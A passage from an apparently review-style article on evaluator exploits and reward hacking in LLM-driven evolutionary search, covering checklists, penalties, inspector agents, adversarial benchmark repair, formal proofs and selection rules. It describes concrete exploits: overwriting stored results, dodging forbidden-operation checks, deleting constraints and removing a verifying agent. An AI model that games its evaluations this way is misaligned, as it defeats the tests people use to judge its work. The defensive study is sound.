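The share of optimisations with such unmatched gains rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Theory predicts such a rise whenever selection on an imperfect score runs longer, so it doesn't show how much comes from luck and how much from exploits. Timing the winners again would remove most of the luck. An auditor could then read the programs that still did better only on the visible tasks and separate the exploits from the kernels that had merely adapted to those tasks.

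## Trials of stricter evaluation

In the audit by Oved and colleagues, the two scorers that checked every output for validity accepted no exploits, while the other three all accepted some. A stricter evaluator can therefore work when the designer knows what to check. Most of the defences below are meant for gaps the designer has not thought of, and few have been tested in a controlled trial.

### Google's checklist

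Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, an undated page of guidance for AlphaEvolve users, recommends six measures.

| Measure | Fault it addresses | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reject programs that contain forbidden operations | Programs that reach into the evaluator or the machine | An exploit written with ordinary operations |
| Check that code outside the marked blocks is unchanged | Edits to code that enforces the rules | An exploit inside the blocks |
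| Run the program twice on the same input | Results that depend on chance | An exploit that works every time |
| Check the running time | Answers stored in advance | A program that wastes time before it prints a stored answer |
| Keep the scoring code where the language model can't see it | Code written to suit the scorer | An exploit found by trial and error |
| Test the winner on held-out data | Overfitting | An exploit that works equally well on new data |

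Google Cloud gives no measurements of how well these work, but earlier cases suggest how some would have performed. A check on locked code would have rejected the program that returned the whole cache at round 1,264 of the long run by Poudel and colleagues. The evaluator also parses each program to look for the names of forbidden operations, such as "eval" and "exec", which run text as code, or "inspect", which examines other code. The AlphaEvolve program that redefined the length of a list would have passed this second check, because defining a new type of list requires none of the forbidden operations.

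Hiding the scoring code helps only against exploits that depend on reading it. GenProg made random edits without using the contents of its tests, but selection still led to patches that exploited those tests. Hiding the checks from the Darwin Gödel Machine made hacking less frequent but did not prevent it.

Google also recommends fixed random seeds, so that a program gets the same score each time. Fixed seeds stop a program from winning by luck on one run, but they also let the search adapt to one set of random numbers, as Ofria's organisms adapted to a test with constant inputs. The final validation should therefore use new seeds as well as new data.

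*Harmony Harness* (2026) evolves the software that surrounds a language model when it works as an agent. One variant scored 100 on the 30 security tasks used for selection, compared with 46.7 for the original software, but the perfect score was an artefact. In other runs, the search repeatedly produced variants that hard-coded the pattern of crashes in the search tasks. Such variants have no advantage on tasks with a different pattern, so the researchers judge security on held-out tasks.

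Google places held-out validation after the experiment. Using the held-out data during the search would expose problems earlier, but a user who keeps changing the evaluator until the held-out result looks good is also selecting on that data.

### Penalties and partial credit

Many evaluators subtract a penalty when a candidate breaks a constraint. Suppose the best valid program scores 100, and another reaches 130 by breaking a constraint.

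- With a penalty of 20, the second program scores 130 − 20 = 110 and wins.
- With a penalty of 50, it scores 130 − 50 = 80 and loses.

The penalty has to exceed the most that any program could gain by breaking the constraint, and a designer seldom knows that amount beforehand. Google advises increasing the penalty substantially and, if that fails, adding a sentence to the problem description saying that such solutions are invalid whatever they score. The sentence may influence the language model, but it doesn't change which programs selection favours.

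A companion page, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, suggests −10,000 or −100,000 for programs that fail a check. Whether the evaluator returns this number as the score or adds it to the score can determine whether an exploit still wins. In the transaction-scheduling task that Oved and colleagues audited, the top exploit scored 21,277, while complete schedules reached about 4,400. The exploit would still have won with 11,277 if the evaluator had subtracted 10,000 from its score, but would have come last if the evaluator had returned −10,000 instead.

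The same page recommends partial credit, even for hard constraints. A program that passes four of five tests should get 0.8, because AlphaEvolve ignores programs that get no score, so a near miss would not inform the search. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for keeping failures. It tested three open-source systems for language-model-driven evolution on ten problems in computer systems. In one experiment, OpenEvolve retried programs that failed. On a task that reorders database tables, one candidate hit the 600-second time limit. Its repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

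That candidate had failed without exploiting the evaluation. Partial credit is riskier when it lets an invalid program compete with valid ones. If the score is the share of tests passed plus a speed bonus of up to 0.5, a very fast program that fails one test in five can score 1.3, while a slower correct one scores 1.2. The designer can avoid this by giving the bonus only to programs that pass every test. The score that Georgiev and colleagues used for sets of numbers had the same effect.

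### Limited edits and full rewrites

One of the ten problems in *Let the Barbarians In* concerned language models made of many specialised parts, called experts, which run on several processors. Each candidate program decides how many copies of each expert to run and where to put them, and part of its score depends on how evenly it spreads the work. One candidate got a high score for balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

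That check covers only this exploit. For a more general defence, they recommend restricting how the language model may change a program. In a full rewrite, the model returns the whole file, whereas limited edits like AlphaEvolve's replace only named passages, so the system can keep the rest fixed. In one task, the programs had to place models on processors without exceeding the processors' memory. A full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the new program caught the resulting error and kept running. In Cloudcast, where only the path-finding function was supposed to change, a full rewrite left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90%.

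Cheng and colleagues write that full rewrites made exploits significantly more frequent and more subtle than limited edits did, but they give no counts. They also had a language model judge 420 search records. Reward hacking is among the nine types of failure listed, but they don't report how often each type occurred. The two cases show that full rewrites can remove a constraint. Measuring how much limited edits help would require running the same searches many times with each kind of edit and counting the exploits.

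In another of their cases, the search had to improve a team of language-model agents that write software. The score was 1/(1 + number of failures), counting failures of coordination, memory and verification. The original team completed 40% of the programs in a benchmark. This rose to 47% when the search could change the agents' roles and communication, and to 53% when it could add new ways of checking their work. When it could also change the number and types of agents, the search removed the agent that verified the work, and success fell to 30%. The score rewarded this removal because a team that verifies nothing can't have a verification failure. These are single results from three different set-ups, but they illustrate how giving a search more freedom can make a weak score more harmful.

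Limited edits protect the rest of the file only if the software enforces the limits. Cheng and colleagues assume that code outside the marked blocks can't change when the model makes limited edits. But OpenEvolve, one of the three systems in the study, did not enforce that restriction in the runs by Poudel and colleagues. Enforcement wouldn't have prevented the unbalanced load, because the candidate program was meant to determine how to treat each expert.

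However, a search confined to small edits may never reach a program with a very different structure. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before allowing full rewrites, the user should remove from the file any code that doesn't need to evolve.

### A second agent that inspects candidates

The critique agent for AlphaEvolve examines an experiment before it starts. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that inspects every candidate during the search. One agent writes a program and the evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars suspected exploits from becoming parents, so an exploit that the second agent recognises has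 no descendants.

The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. They used a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model to write the programs, with and without access to a database of earlier attempts. The weaker model did all the inspecting. Each set-up had two runs of 40 million tokens.

| Model writing the programs | Access to earlier attempts | Candidates flagged | Best valid score with inspection | Best valid score without |
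|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| Weaker | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

In the figures Ishibashi and colleagues report, the stronger model scored the same with inspection as without it in one set-up and lower in the other, although they write that inspection improved its results. One likely reason is that inspection used tokens from the same budget as generating candidates. The stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates when the second agent was inspecting them. With only two runs per set-up, the differences could also be due to luck.

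The paper reports no error rates for the inspector, so readers can't tell how many of the flagged programs were legitimate or how many exploits it missed. The scores give a little indirect evidence. Without inspection, the stronger model's highest recorded scores exceeded 10 billion. With inspection, no score that high survived in any of the four runs, and the inspector flagged about 236 candidates across them. It therefore seems to have caught the most blatant exploits, but these figures wouldn't reveal an exploit that added a few millionths to the score.

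Checking scores against an upper limit would also have caught the blatant exploits, with much less work than inspection. The total area of the circles can't exceed 1, the area of the square, and this limits the sum of 26 radii to about 2.88. In the runs without inspection, the researchers discarded scores above 3 at the end. The exploits could still become parents during those runs, yet the stronger model's best valid score was at least as high as with inspection. Takeover by exploits may have done little harm because Vesper takes 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring four-fifths of the population, so valid programs would still have produced some of the offspring. Inspection may be more useful on problems with no known upper limit on the score.

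The researchers conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they compared only two models on one problem, and their count depends on an inspector whose error rates are unknown. The weaker model may also be bad at recognising its own exploits. However, its scores without inspection never rose above 2.636, so it can't have produced any blatant exploits.

If an inspector misses one kind of exploit, candidates that use it survive and reproduce while those the inspector catches disappear, as happened with Ofria's screening. Dharna and colleagues include a case in which evolution fooled a language model used as the scorer. The search was meant to find prompts that would make another model give unsafe replies, but it ended up with prompts so unusual that the scorer rated safe replies as unsafe. The researchers replaced the scorer with a judge that compares replies with one another.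 They found the judge more resilient, though the account gives no figures.

### Tests that evolve against the candidates

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) searched for short sorting networks by evolving both the networks and the tests used to evaluate them. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps two items if they are in the wrong order. For three items, comparing the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again will sort any input. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, and finally 1, 2, 3. For 16 items, the best network known at the time used 60 comparisons.

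Hillis evolved 65,536 sorting networks on a grid and scored each by the share of test inputs it sorted correctly. After a few generations, almost all the viable networks passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer showed which networks were better. The population also stopped improving after a few hundred generations. By then, one or a few good networks and their variants made up most of it, and they would have had to get temporarily worse before improving further. The best network from these runs needed 65 comparisons.

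He then added a second population of "parasites", each a group of 10 to 20 test inputs. A parasite's score was the number of its tests that the network at the same place on the grid failed. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort anything, so 65,536 tests are enough to check a 16-item network completely. If a network fails only one of them, 20 random tests will reveal the flaw about once in 3,300 evaluations. Once a parasite contains that input, it scores whenever it meets a network with the flaw, so selection spreads the input, and does so quickly when many networks share the flaw.

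With parasites, the best network needed 61 comparisons, and the runs kept improving for tens of thousands of generations. Hillis calls the results consistently better and faster, but he reports only the best network from each method and doesn't give the number of runs. He also started every network with 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs share, which made the search easier.

Later researchers found that co-evolution often fails. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, review three common problems.

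- In cycling, the populations chase each other as in rock-paper-scissors and make no overall progress.
- In overspecialisation, candidates become good at part of the task and do badly on the rest.
- In disengagement, one population gets so far ahead that it wins every contest. Everyone within a population then has the same score, and selection has nothing to work with.

They demonstrate disengagement with two populations, each of 25 strings of 100 bits. A string wins a contest if it has more ones than its opponent. When random mutations were equally likely to produce ones and zeros, both populations evolved to 100 ones. When mutation favoured ones in the first population and zeros in the second, the first soon won every contest and selection stopped. After that, only mutation changed the strings, moving them towards about 75 ones in the first population and 25 in the second.

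Several remedies exist, but Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge write that no panacea has been found. One is an archive of earlier winners that later candidates also have to beat, which helps against cycling. Another, called reduced virulence, stops rewarding tests for defeating every opponent. If a test defeats a share x of its opponents, its fitness is 2x/v − x²/v², where v is a setting between 0.5 and 1. With v = 0.5, a test that defeats half its opponents gets the maximum of 1, and a test that defeats all of them gets 0. In the original version the designer chooses v in advance, while later versions adjust it during the run.

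Evolving tests is harder when the correct answers are uncertain. Hillis always knew what a sorted list should look like, but *CoCoEvo* (2025) uses language models to evolve both programs and tests, and the models sometimes write tests with wrong answers. Every correct program fails a test that requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. If the search rewards tests that programs fail, such a test gets a perfect score, and faulty tests can take over the population by exploiting its fitness function. *CoCoEvo* instead favours tests that good programs pass and that still distinguish between programs. Reduced virulence with v = 0.5 would also eliminate a test that no program can pass, but not a faulty test that half the programs happen to pass.

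### Attacking an evaluator to repair it

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to repair evaluators, though for benchmarks that test agents on a computer's command line, not for evolutionary search. The researchers first told three leading language models to pass 1,968 tasks without solving them, and did not show them the scoring code. At least one model succeeded on each of 323 tasks, or 16%. A language model judged which passes were exploits, and the researchers found no false positives when they checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand. Because the models were told to cheat, the 16% measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often agents exploit them unprompted.

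The repair loop has three agents. A hacker tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task, a fixer changes the evaluator to block the attack, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The system keeps the change only if the solver still passes. Without the solver, the fixer could block every attack by rejecting everything, which would be a form of disengagement. The loop repeats for up to ten rounds. The hacker can read the scoring code, and fixers working on tasks that use the same code share their repairs.

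The researchers built the repairs with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested them with a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Attempts that passed | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, previously known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest attempts | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, previously known exploits | 50% | 39% |
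| Terminal Bench, attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

The finished KernelBench evaluator at first rejected every honest attempt as well as every attack. To save time, the researchers had used a single reference solution instead of an honest agent. That solution never used the standard way of submitting a kernel, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. The researchers then had the fixer relax two of its defences, after which the evaluator accepted 98% of honest attempts and still rejected every attack. They ran this test on only one task, though the KernelBench tasks they repaired all share the same scoring code.

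The 77 Terminal Bench tasks differ more from one another, and the repairs there were less complete. With three attempts per task and no hints, the share of tasks with at least one successful attack fell from 56% to 30%. This measure is more relevant to a search that makes many attempts than the share of attacks that succeed. An evolutionary search may make thousands of attempts, so the remaining gaps would matter a great deal. The repairs also made the evaluators stricter about honest work. Zhong and colleagues found that some evaluators rejected valid but unusual solutions, which could be the ones the designer of an evolutionary search most wants to find.

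The loop can block only the exploits that its hacker finds. It worked much better against attacks that models devised than against attacks that people had published. The loop cannot fix some tasks, because doing the work and faking it leave the same evidence. These tasks need a different set-up that lets the evaluator observe more.

### Formal proof as an evaluator

A formal proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs it tries. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as having a specification that states precisely what the program must do, the code that implements it, and a proof that the code meets the specification. A separate program checks the proof. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this purpose, the programmer adds notes to the code and the verifier tries to complete the proof automatically. In Lean, a person or a language model writes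 the proof, and a component called the kernel checks it.

The proof check gives only a pass or a fail, and it doesn't measure qualities that the specification leaves out, such as speed. A search could use it as a filter and rank the programs that pass by another score. A specification that covers every possible input would exclude programs that work only on the tested inputs. However, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a correct program may fail in Dafny because it lacks the intermediate statements that the verifier needs to complete the proof.

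Even a reliable proof checker needs some of the protections on Google's list. A Lean file can declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a candidate could assume what it was supposed to prove. It could also change a definition to make the claim easier. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of algebra problems in Lean, therefore rejects any submission that contains words such as "axiom" or "unsafe". It then checks that the original statements and definitions are present, unchanged and in order, before the kernel checks the proof.

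After these precautions, a successful check shows that the program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what the designer wanted. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, like the tests that GenProg's empty output passed, then a program that prints nothing could be proved correct. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

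Proof systems don't supply that requirement. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which uses a language model to search for proofs about programs in Lean, starts from an existing specification and doesn't cover translating one from ordinary language. If a language model does the translation, someone who knows the goal should read the resulting specification. This is manageable for a task like sorting, because the two requirements fit in a few lines however long the evolved program becomes.

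## Trials of different selection rules

The safeguards tried so far mostly change what the evaluator accepts. A designer can also change how parents are selected, so that an exploit gains less from a high score. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) says that people who use evolutionary search often deal with exploits by trial and error. It also suggests having a person judge candidates during the search, though a person can judge far fewer than a computer can score.

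### Novelty search

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that a reasonable score can lead a search into a dead end. Suppose a two-legged robot's score is the distance it travels. Early robots score best by falling as far forward as they can. The first robots to attempt a walking rhythm fall sooner, so selection removes them. Novelty search ignores the score and favours candidates that behave differently from those already produced.

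The designer has to decide how to describe a candidate's behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The neighbours μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already explored. In a simulated maze, Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behaviour by where it stopped, and measured the squared distance between stopping places. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot that stops 10 units from each of its three nearest neighbours has a novelty of 100, even if it is further from the goal.

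The neural networks that steered the robots were evolved with the same method under three selection rules. The first favoured novelty, the second favoured robots that stopped close to the goal, and the third chose parents at random.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
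| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the closeness rule about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, and a robot has to pass through places with much lower scores to get there. Rewarding closeness was no more useful than selecting at random. (A later passage in the paper gives its count as four instead of three, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

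Novelty search worked even with a crude description of behaviour. When the researchers divided the hard maze into a grid and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, four squares were enough. Across 24 grid sizes, only 4 of 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The search did much worse when they described behaviour by the score itself, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in quite different places can be equally far from the goal, and they then count as identical.

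They also tested novelty search on a simulated two-legged robot. Across 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search travelled an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when the search selected for distance. The best single result was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with selection for distance.

### Misleading scores and exploits

In the maze, the score misleads the search along the way, but no robot can score higher than one that reaches the goal. An exploit, however, scores higher than candidates that the designer would prefer. The maze experiments therefore show that a search can escape a misleading score, but they don't test whether novelty search prevents exploits.

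Some cases combine a flawed criterion with a search that stops short of the best score. Sims's tall creatures earned a score for walking by falling over, but a creature that walked fast enough would have outscored them. Novelty search might have helped there, because it rewards behavior unlike what it has already found, and after several ways of falling, another would earn little.

The same effect would limit an exploit's takeover of the population, because once k candidates behave exactly like the exploit, the next copy has a novelty of zero, however high its score. But novelty search can favour an exploit when it first appears. The first program to delete a file of expected output, for example, may well do something that no earlier program did. The designer also has to choose a final candidate, and choosing by score would bring the exploit back. Lehman and Stanley suggest passing the most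 promising results of novelty search to an ordinary search for fine-tuning, but that search would again favour any exploit of the score.

Evolutionary search can also exploit a measure of behaviour. In the third maze, a robot could leave through the gaps into the empty space outside and stop somewhere new each time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than rewarding closeness to the goal. A fault in the simulator could do more damage. If it threw a robot 1,000 units away from its nearest neighbours, the robot's novelty would be a million.

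### Keeping several kinds of candidate

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), keeps the score but limits competition to candidates of the same kind. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into cells. The search then works as follows:

1. It fills some of the cells with random candidates.
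2. It picks a stored candidate at random and makes a mutated copy.
3. It measures the copy's score and features, and finds the cell it belongs to.
4. It stores the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy outscores the current occupant.

*Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) describes the aim of MAP-Elites as filling as many cells as possible and improving the best candidate in each. In the original experiments, MAP-Elites matched or beat the other methods even at finding the single best candidate. Like the maze results, this is evidence about escaping dead ends.

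An exploit that stays in one of 100 filled cells supplies about 1% of the parents, whereas in the earlier tournament example the exploit spread to over 99% of the population in nine generations. This protection depends on which features define the cells. If the features are program length and running time, mutations can make an exploit longer by adding useless lines and slower by adding a pause, so its descendants can spread to other cells and replace every legitimate program they outscore.

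AlphaEvolve's database uses a scheme based on MAP-Elites, and its users still encountered exploits frequently. They did not compare the scheme with a plain population, so it may have reduced the number of exploits. A map also gives the designer several kinds of candidate to inspect, which could help if the highest-scoring one is an exploit.

Another approach is to select on several objectives without adding them into a single score. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and the search favours candidates that nothing dominates. Suppose three programs have these results:

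- The first has a speed of 130 and gets 20% of its answers right.
- The second has a speed of 100 and gets 95% right.
- The third has a speed of 90 and gets 90% right.

The second program dominates the third. The first survives because no other program is faster, although it may be fast only because it skips most of the work. Selecting on both objectives doesn't remove this exploit, but it keeps the second program, and the designer doesn't have to guess how heavily to penalize wrong answers. A program that overwrites the stored results could still score best on both objectives and dominate all the others.

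Novelty can be one of several objectives. In a 2009 study that Lehman and Stanley describe, Mouret repeated the maze experiment with a different evolutionary method. Selecting for novelty alone found solutions fastest, while combining novelty with the score found more exact solutions. Lehman and Stanley caution that a search with added objectives can still reach dead ends, and that splitting one objective into several can make a problem harder.

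### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Evolution strategies use another selection rule, combining many perturbed candidates instead of copying a winner. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to train language models with billions of parameters. They claim that it is less prone to exploits than reinforcement learning.

Each round starts with the model's current parameters, θ. The computer makes N copies, adds random noise σεₙ to all the parameters of copy n, and gives the copy a reward Rₙ for its answers. It then changes the parameters as follows:

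θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N), where Zₙ = (Rₙ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

α controls the size of the step. Suppose there is one parameter and two copies, with ε equal to +1 for the first copy and −1 for the second, and rewards of 8 and 6. The average reward is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so Z is +1 for the first copy and −1 for the second. Both terms in the sum equal 1, and the parameter increases by α, towards the better copy. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, far fewer than the 10,000 or more used in earlier work on much smaller networks.

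They compared this with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning method. The model writes several answers to the same question, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities. GRPO then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It can also include a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model.

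Qiu and colleagues give two reasons why an evolution strategy should find fewer exploits. The first is that it favours parameters whose neighbours also do well. Suppose a broad range of legitimate settings for one parameter earns a reward of 0.8. An exploit earns 1, but only within 0.01 of a particular setting, and settings just outside that range earn nothing. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 8% of copies made around the exploit still earn the reward. The average across all the copies is therefore 0.08, too low to keep the strategy there.

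The second reason is that the two methods introduce randomness at different points. GRPO samples every token, so if a nonsense symbol has a 0.1% chance at each of 100 positions, it appears in nearly 10% of answers, and GRPO can reinforce it if it raises the reward. In the evolution strategy, each perturbed copy always chooses its most probable token, so the symbol appears only if the perturbation makes it the most probable token at some position.

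### The short-answer experiment

To test for exploits, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. For "3 + 5 =", the answer "The answer is 8." is 15 characters too long and gets −15, while "8" gets the maximum of 0. So do "7" and "#", because the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

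They trained on only two questions and tested on eight others, with four runs for each setting. The table gives their results, with rewards rescaled so that −2,000 becomes 0 and a perfect match becomes 1.

| Method | Drift penalty | Average reward | Average drift | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
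| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategy, more noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when it had a low penalty or none. The evolution strategy never did, even with no penalty. A moderate penalty prevented this in GRPO, which then earned nearly as much reward as the evolution strategy, though with more drift.

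The experiment is small. If each run had a one-in-four chance of producing nonsense, four runs would all avoid it 32% of the time, and the eight evolution strategy runs in the table would all avoid it 10% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many of the GRPO runs failed.

Qiu and colleagues also left the failed models out of the averages. This probably explains why GRPO seems to drift least without a penalty, since the models that drifted furthest may be missing from that row. They point out that the strategy avoided exploits while earning about as much reward as GRPO with little or no penalty, but the GRPO figures exclude the failed runs. The table therefore can't show whether the strategy would still avoid nonsense if it pushed the reward as high as those runs did.

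The reward could have gone higher. If the rescaling is linear, a reward of 0.919 means that answers missed the target length by about 160 characters on average. The researchers measured reward and drift, using drift as a stand-in for how well the model still answered questions. A model that had learned to reply "7" to the sum might not have stood out on these measures.

### Follow-up work in 2026

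No one seems to have directly replicated this result yet. In a poster for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Qiu and colleagues still list "less tendency to reward hacking" among the advantages of evolution strategies, and cite the same short-answer experiment as evidence. Other researchers have compared the two methods, but they measured accuracy, drift and forgetting rather than exploits.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that GRPO did slightly better than the evolution strategy in most combinations of model and task, contrary to the original results. In one experiment, they trained a model on number puzzles and tracked its accuracy on an unrelated benchmark. This accuracy stayed stable under GRPO, but under the evolution strategy it fell by about 10% from its best level, and kept falling after the model had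 stopped improving at the puzzles. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the forgetting result comes from one model, one small training set and one benchmark, so it may partly be due to overfitting.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a larger model on four tasks in turn. When they trained on each task separately, the evolution strategy matched or beat GRPO. After all four tasks, accuracy on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with the strategy and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, the model's score rose 2.2 points with the strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. The model drifted slightly less with the strategy than with GRPO on the first task, but in later stages the strategy changed its answers on other tasks more. For example, training on mathematics shifted the model's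 chemistry answers by 0.62 with the strategy and 0.01 with GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that models trained with evolution strategies are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. Low drift on eight simple questions is weak evidence for that, and the later studies suggest that drift doesn't stay low in longer training.

A method that needed no drift penalty would still be useful, because the penalty can make results worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting where GRPO-style training without a penalty was already making exploits less common. A strong penalty removed this benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A drift penalty helps only if the original model behaves better than the model that training would produce without the penalty.

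### Exploits that survive perturbation

The averaging argument applies only to exploits that small changes destroy. In the one-parameter example, suppose the exploit works within 0.3 of its best setting instead of 0.01. About 99.7% of the perturbed copies then still earn the reward, so their average is 0.997, which is higher than the legitimate solution's 0.8. The exploit has the higher average once it works within about 0.13 of its best setting, which is slightly more than the standard deviation of the noise.

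A very large reward can also make up for a narrow range. If the narrow exploit earned 100 instead of 1, the average around it would be about 8. The update rule divides by the standard deviation, which limits how far a single large reward can move the parameters. But if one copy in 30 finds the exploit and the others all earn the same lower reward, that copy's Z is about 5 and the others' are about −0.2, so the step still goes mostly towards the exploit.

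An exploit need not be fragile. A model that answers every question with "#" might withstand noise better than one that gives correct one-word answers, since it has less to get right. In the Q\*bert case, averaging did not filter out the exploit.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need direct evidence for their explanation of why the two methods behave differently. One test would be to add the evolution strategy's noise to the GRPO models that produced nonsense. If the nonsense disappeared and the reward fell, averaging would plausibly explain why the strategy avoided the nonsense. If the models kept producing nonsense and earning the reward, the strategy had probably never come across the exploit, and might find it in a longer run or from a different starting model.
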